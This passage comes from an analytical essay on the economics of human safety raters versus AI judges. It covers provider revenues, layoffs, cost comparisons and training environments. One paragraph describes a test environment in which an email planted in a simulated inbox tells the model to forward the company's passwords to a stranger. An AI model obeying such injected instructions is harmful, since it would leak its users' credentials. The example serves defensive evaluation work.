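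That fits the evidence that hurried raters reward style over accuracy. But it compares careful people with careless people, and a developer considering dropping raters needs to compare careful people with a good AI judge. The metaphor example does show that an attentive reader can notice a fault that an automatic score encourages. The developer can then add a check for that fault to the judge's instructions, so the developer may need such a reader only occasionally.

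White makes a broader case in an undated interview by Asplund, in *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*. Prolific sells access to participants, so she has a similar interest. She calls it a misconception that human data is a temporary bubble, and expects it to remain essential for at least ten years. Her reasons are of different kinds:

- Smarter models need more checking for safety and trustworthiness.
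- Companies need people who understand different cultures and languages.
- Developers' internal teams lack some kinds of people, and developers sometimes want a second opinion from outside.
- Regulation will require more people to validate what models produce.

Her point about culture is the strongest because it concerns people's opinions, which a developer can't confirm without asking them. Developers can do more checking without more human labels, since a few hundred can correct millions of AI ones. A second opinion is valuable only if it differs from the first for good reasons. Regulation could make human raters necessary even where they are less accurate than a model, but she doesn't name a rule that would require them. She also concedes that models are starting to surpass the knowledge of the experts who trained them.

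### If models judge better than raters

Both executives' concessions support the opposing view, that models will soon judge better than the people developers hire. Older models have already beaten ordinary raters at fact-checking and paid reviewers at finding bugs. Raters are also inconsistent, and some consult a chatbot when rating. When a model and a rater disagree on a factual question, a developer may soon do better to trust the model.

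A rater who is less accurate than an AI judge can still be useful, however, as long as the two make different mistakes. If the judge is right on 95% of 10,000 answers, the rater is right on 80%, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 2,300 answers. The judge is right about most of these, but they include 400 of its 500 mistakes, which an expert can find by reviewing only the disagreements.

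A second AI judge could do the same job. If it were also 95% accurate but shared half of the first judge's mistakes, the two would disagree on 500 answers, and 250 of the first judge's mistakes would be among them. Assume that a human rating costs $1, an AI label one cent and an expert's review $17:

| Second reader | Mistakes found | Expert reviews | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human rater | 400 of 500 | 2,300 | about $49,000 |
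| Another AI judge | 250 of 500 | 500 | about $8,600 |
| Expert reads everything | 500 of 500 | 10,000 | $170,000 |

The human rater finds 150 more mistakes than the second AI judge for about $40,000 more, or roughly $270 per extra mistake. A developer might pay that to catch an answer that helps someone make a nerve agent, but not to catch a joke in poor taste. The comparison depends heavily on how many mistakes the two AI judges share. If they shared only a fifth, the second AI judge would find as many mistakes as the human rater for less money.

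## Whether the providers' business depends on human ratings

Developers could go on buying some human ratings and still spend far less on them, which would leave rating providers with much smaller businesses. The argument that this will happen has three premises:

1. Providers earn most of their money from ratings.
2. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training will make those ratings unnecessary.
3. Providers can't sell AI developers anything else.

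If all three premises are true, providers will lose most of what developers pay them. They could still find other customers, so the argument holds only if there are too few of these. The premises also have to be about the same product. For example, evidence that a model can judge which of two answers is safer is little help in predicting the future of a company that mostly sells coding tasks.

### Where the money comes from

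The most detailed recent figures are for Mercor, the expert marketplace, and come from financial documents seen by the technology news site The Information and reported in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it, or roughly $559 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

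Gross revenue is what customers pay before Mercor pays its experts. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (roughly, "The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"), a Chinese summary of the same reporting by 茄子 (2026). Mercor's gross margin, the share left after those payments, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. At 33%, Mercor would have kept about $200 million of the $614 million to cover its own staff, software and offices.

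Headlines often give a much larger number, $2 billion, which is annualized revenue (June's revenue multiplied by 12). The two figures are roughly consistent. Sacra puts Mercor's annualized revenue at $760 million at the end of 2025, and steady percentage growth from there to $2 billion in June would mean about $640 million in revenue over the six months. But nearly all the published numbers come from either The Information's documents or Mercor itself, so several articles with the same figure aren't independent confirmation of it.

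*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced in November 2026 that Mercor, which Foody runs, had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Some of that money bought shares from employees, but Mercor hasn't disclosed how much (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). At June's pace and a 33% margin, Mercor would keep about $660 million a year before its own costs. The valuation is about 30 times that, so investors are clearly betting on growth. This is weak evidence about whether human ratings will stay necessary, because investors can be wrong and Mercor is also promising them new products and new customers.

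None of these figures isolates safety ratings, or even ratings in general. When Mercor had just passed $100 million in annualized revenue, Palazzolo's *The Valuation Puzzle of Post-Training AI Startups* described its contractors as rating a model's answers or teaching it a better approach. By July 2026 the company was emphasizing the tasks and scoring rules its experts write. Surge AI's reported $1 billion covers everything it sells. Anthropic's system cards list the kinds of safety work outside raters do but give no amounts.

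It is therefore unproven that providers earn most of their revenue from ratings, and the large expert marketplaces probably don't earn most of theirs from *safety* ratings. If safety ratings brought in 5% of Mercor's revenue and developers suddenly stopped buying them, Mercor would make up the loss in about ten days at its growth rate in the first half of 2026, which was about 17% a month. A small company that sold only safety comparisons would be in much more danger.

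### Revenue when people judge a smaller share

AI judges can already label many harm comparisons for less than a cent each, and weak-to-strong training might let general raters replace some experts. But people still have to check the judge, report their own opinions and find cases that the policy doesn't cover. "Unnecessary" is therefore too strong, at least for now. It is more likely that people will judge a much smaller share of the items, and this doesn't have to reduce what providers earn:

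revenue = items judged × share sent to people × price per item

Here are three invented cases:

| Case | Items judged | Share sent to people | Human ratings | Price | Revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People judge everything | 1 million | 100% | 1 million | $2 | $2 million |
| AI judges most, experts the rest | 20 million | 2% | 400,000 | $40 | $16 million |
| AI judges most, general raters the rest | 20 million | 2% | 400,000 | $2 | $0.8 million |

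When an AI judge does most of the rating, people make 60% fewer ratings than before. The provider's revenue rises eightfold if the remaining ratings need experts and falls by more than half if they don't. Revenue stays the same at a price of $5 per rating. The formula doesn't guarantee that the price will rise when the human share falls, so the premise about AI feedback isn't enough to show whether revenue will rise or fall.

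The formula can also make growth look easier than it is, because the share of items sent to people may fall as fast as the number of items rises. For example, the 500 human labels that corrected an AI judge's figures for 100,000 answers would also be enough for ten million. The share sent to people would drop from 0.5% to 0.005%, and the provider would still sell 500 labels, for $20,000 at $40 each.

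A provider sells more of this kind of checking only when there are more separate things to check. Checking 15 types of harm in 20 languages would take 150,000 labels, which would cost $6 million at $40 each. A developer that repeated this for three new models each year would spend $18 million a year.

Pay for skilled work seems to be high. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that platforms such as Mercor were recruiting professionals at $100 an hour or more. Pay for general work has fallen in at least one case, when Mercor replaced its Musen project for Meta with a lower-paid one.

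A project for Anthropic shows how much work a human comparison can take. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes about 1,000 software engineers working through Snorkel AI, a data company, on a project it calls Marlin. An engineer picks a real software project, writes a request for a change to it, reads the code that two models produce, and chooses the better version. The engineer then sends follow-up requests to see how the models handle a longer conversation.

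Two of the engineers said Snorkel paid them $280 a task and that each task took about an hour, sometimes longer if a reviewer sent it back. If Snorkel kept a third of the price, as Mercor does, Anthropic would be paying about $420 a task. The same money could buy about 42,000 AI labels at a cent each.

Each Marlin task ends with a choice that is an ordinary preference label, the product that AI feedback was supposed to replace first. Anthropic was still paying a great deal for these human comparisons more than three years after it published Constitutional AI, a method for training on AI feedback. However, Marlin is about code that is clear and easy to maintain. One task asked for a security fix to block a type of attack, but judging whether code resists attackers is different from judging what a chatbot should refuse.

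### Selling tasks instead of ratings

Providers have already found other things to sell to the same developers. The product that gets the most attention is the training environment, a simulated workplace or software system in which a model practices tasks and gets a score. According to Foody (2026), in *Mercor to acquire Deeptune*, an environment has three parts:

- the software in which the work takes place
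- the tasks that the model has to complete
- the verifiers, which check whether it succeeded

Mercor's experts write the tasks and verifiers. Deeptune, the New York startup that Mercor bought in July 2026, builds the software and has copied hundreds of business applications, including spreadsheets and Salesforce. Foody had personally invested in Deeptune about three months before the purchase, and he told Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, that he did so mainly because of the prospect of buying it. Mercor had also bought Sepal AI, which makes training data, tests and environments, according to *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026), an announcement by Orrick, the law firm that advised on the deal.

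Edwin Chen of Surge AI gave Every an example of an environment in June 2026. The model gets access to a company's Slack messages and shared files, including 30 PDFs and 20 Word documents, and has to update the revenue forecast for 2026. One email contains early forecasts, and a later email from the same person corrects the numbers. The model succeeds only if it finds both emails and uses the later one.

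A program can check the final numbers here, so no rater has to compare answers. But a person who knows the work had to think of the trap, make it realistic and decide the right forecast. If the task also asked for a memo explaining the change, someone would have to write a rubric, which an AI judge could then use to grade each memo.

| Product | What a person decides | How the developer uses the decision |
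|---|---|---|
| Preference label | Which of two answers is better | As one example among thousands for a reward model |
| Rubric | What a good answer to one task must contain | To grade every answer to that task |
| Training environment | Which tasks matter and what counts as success | To score every attempt, often by several models |

Environments and rubrics still contain a lot of human judgment, but the developer can reuse it much more. Suppose experts spend ten hours on each of 500 tasks at $100 an hour, which costs $500,000. If a model tries each task 1,000 times during training, the developer gets 500,000 scored attempts for $1 of expert time each, plus the cost of software and computing. In the same 5,000 hours, the experts could have made 75,000 comparisons at four minutes each.

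This reuse could reduce the demand for experts, since 500 good tasks can support a lot of training. But demand keeps up because tasks stop being useful as models improve. Reinforcement learning needs some attempts to score better than others, so a model learns nothing more from a task it completes every time. The developer then has to buy harder tasks, just as it has to buy new red-teaming attacks once a model can resist the old ones. If models improve faster, developers need new tasks sooner, which is good for providers as long as people can still write tasks that are hard enough.

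*Investing in Deeptune* (Mascorro and Casado, 2026) presents environments where models can practice as a move away from "static" human-annotated datasets. Marco Mascorro and Martin Casado have an obvious interest in the idea, because they work at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led Deeptune's main funding round. Environments are also only partly a move away from human work, given what Mercor's experts do. Edwin Chen also told Every that a model needs basic skills, such as following instructions and not making things up, before an environment is much use to it.

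He also said that Surge AI had trained a model in an office environment with no access to coding tools, and that the model still got much better at coding. He thinks it had learned general skills, such as noticing when one file supersedes another. If skills transfer this easily, a developer may not need a separate set of tasks for every profession, which could hurt providers. Surge AI had not yet published the result, so it is hard to know how widely it applies.

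Some safety work can be done in environments. For example, a provider could build a simulated inbox containing an email that tells the model to forward the company's passwords to a stranger. A program can check whether the passwords left the inbox, so nobody needs to rate the model's reply. The question of how people break into office buildings is harder to check this way, because someone has to decide whether the answer is too specific. A developer could write a rubric and have an AI judge apply it, but would need to test the rubric against human opinions of how much detail is too much.

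Models may also take over writing tasks and rubrics, and they already do part of the checking at providers. In Sacra's *Ops lead at Scale AI on using Claude Cowork & Codex*, the interviewer asks a manager at Scale AI what happens after Cowork, Anthropic's AI agent for office work, flags problems in rubrics and passes them to a specialist. Foody wrote in his November announcement that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries (presumably excluding contractors, who cost far more). If models do most of a provider's work, the provider has less to offer a developer that makes better models.

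The premise that providers can't sell developers anything besides human ratings is therefore false today. It could become true if models learn to write good tasks, but that would take an advance beyond the AI feedback and weak-to-strong training in the original argument. 茄子 reports that Mercor considers human experts irreplaceable in complex, high-stakes fields such as law. Mercor recruits lawyers, so it has a commercial interest in that view, but a developer selling a legal assistant would probably want lawyers to test it.

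Providers are also looking for customers outside AI development. Mercor now builds private tests to check whether an AI agent can do a job by a non-AI company's own rules, then helps the company train a model to do it better. Its fundraising material lists Citi, Ramp and Blue Owl as customers. According to 茄子, Mercor forecasts that it will earn more from AI startups and large companies than from foundation-model makers by 2028, and that the model makers' share of its revenue will fall below a third by 2030.

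In the first half of 2026, foundation-model makers outspent Mercor's other customers by about ten to one, so the forecast requires a very large change in two years. Jai Das, whose firm Sapphire Ventures invested in the November round, told Riley that he expects ordinary companies to buy more as free models get good enough to build on. This is reasonable, but few of those companies would need safety ratings for a general chatbot. They would pay to test whether a model can do a specific task correctly, such as processing a refund.

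### Who has lost work, and why

Appen, the Australian crowdwork company, is the best-documented case of decline because it is publicly listed. In Appen's *H1 FY26 results* (2026), revenue from its business outside China, Japan and Korea fell 27% in the first half of 2026, to $43.7 million. The company attributes this to lower volumes of "traditional work", which newer work, including coding, science, finance and robotics, hasn't fully replaced.

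The decline started well before 2026. In the first half of 2023, Appen's revenue fell 24%, to $138.9 million. Capital Brief's *Appen widens first-half loss amid tech slowdown* reports that the company expected continued trouble from a weak technology market and customers rethinking their AI plans. Then Google ended its contract, and revenue for 2024 fell 14%, to $234.3 million. Capital Brief's *Appen trims full-year loss as AI projects boost revenue* reports that revenue would have grown 16% if the Google contract were excluded from both years.

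Google's departure makes Appen's reported growth hard to interpret. Appen's *FY25 results and FY26 outlook* (2026) gives revenue of $230.8 million for 2025 and growth of 4.5%. That growth rate matches a comparison with the $220.9 million Appen earned from customers other than Google in 2024. Compared with Appen's total 2024 revenue of $234.3 million, revenue fell slightly.

Appen's revenue from China, Japan and Korea rose 80% in the first half of 2026, to $76.2 million, which was enough to lift the whole company's revenue by 17%. Most of the growth came from generative AI projects, including work for Chinese technology companies expanding abroad. Some came from ready-made datasets, which Appen can sell again without paying anyone to make new ones.

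Appen's half-year accounts (Appen, 2026) show that it spent 63.3% of its revenue on crowd contractors and employees assigned to projects, compared with 63% a year earlier. Payments to the contractors rose only 6%, but spending on the employees rose 66%. If AI feedback were replacing people inside Appen's products, the combined share would probably have fallen. The figures can't rule out replacement, since Appen might have cut its prices at the same time, and work that customers have automated wouldn't appear in its accounts. But the simplest reading is that Appen lost a big customer and some old types of work, while the work it kept needs as much labor as before.

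Layoffs of raters in 2025 give more direct evidence about chatbots. Business Insider reported that September that xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had laid off at least 500 of the people who labeled its training data, about a third of the team. Most were generalists. xAI told them it was concentrating on specialists and announced that it would make its specialist team ten times larger. If it did, the company moved from cheap ratings to expensive ones, which is closer to the $40 case in the table than to the end of human feedback. But xAI announced this plan on the day of a layoff, so the announcement is weak evidence that the specialist team actually grew that much.

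The same month, Wired reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplied raters for Google's Gemini, had laid off more than 200 people, many with advanced degrees, in at least two rounds. Workers connected the layoffs to a dispute over pay and conditions. Wired also saw internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train a system to rate answers automatically.

Of the losses described here, GlobalLogic's layoffs are the most plausible example of raters losing their jobs to AI feedback. But a plan to automate rating doesn't show that the system was ready, or that it did the work of the people who were laid off. Google could also have moved some of the work to another supplier.

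Scale AI's trouble had a different cause. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Other developers then had to decide whether to show their training plans to a business nearly half owned by a competitor. Reuters reported that Google, Scale AI's largest customer, planned to leave, although it had expected to spend about $200 million with the company that year. In July Scale AI laid off 14% of its employees, about 200 people, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Jason Droege, its interim chief executive, told staff that the company had expanded its generative AI business too quickly.

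None of this shows that Google needed fewer ratings. Handshake's chief executive told Time that demand for his company's services tripled overnight after the Meta deal, so at least some of the money went to Scale AI's competitors. Scale AI's losses or Handshake's gains alone would therefore give a misleading picture of whether the market was growing or shrinking.

Snorkel's layoffs are also weak evidence of falling demand for human feedback. The company cut 13% of its staff in September 2025, according to Business Insider, and by June 2026 it had about 1,000 engineers working on a single project for Anthropic. The layoffs affected Snorkel's own employees, while the engineers are freelancers, so a company can cut staff even when its customers want more human feedback.

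Developers don't publish how many human ratings they each buy across all suppliers, or how many AI labels they use instead. Showing that AI feedback is shrinking the market would require both numbers.

### A few large buyers

A provider can lose most of its business even if human feedback remains essential, because a few developers buy most of what it sells. Appen's five largest customers accounted for 67.9% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 71.4% a year earlier. Mercor gets an even larger share of its revenue from foundation-model makers. In *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear*, Hornstein, who also worked on The Information's story about Mercor's finances, describes this concentration as a risk to the business.

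Developers can leave a provider for reasons unrelated to how well models judge. Google left Scale AI after a competitor bought into it, and Meta left Mercor after the data breach. Providers know this and are looking for more customers. Appen (2026) reported its first deals with two new foundation-model companies in April. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* describes plans for an office in Asia in 2027, partly to sell to Chinese developers.

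A developer can also hire raters itself. Suppose it pays a provider with a 33% margin $100 million a year. The expert raters get $67 million, and the provider keeps $33 million for finding them, managing them and checking their work. If the developer could do this work for $20 million, it would save $13 million a year and keep its instructions off another company's computers.

Mercor's plans could make this more tempting. It expects its margin to rise to 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, according to 茄子. At 56%, Mercor would keep $56 million of the same $100 million. The developer may still think the extra margin worth paying if it comes from software the developer couldn't easily build, such as copies of hundreds of business applications. But if Mercor is charging more for the same lawyers, the developer could try to hire them directly.

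Rating in-house works best when a developer needs the same people all year. Building a recruiting department makes little sense for a project that needs 40 toxicologists for three weeks. xAI employed its own raters and had to lay off 500 people when it decided it had too many generalists, whereas a developer that used a provider could have ordered fewer ratings.
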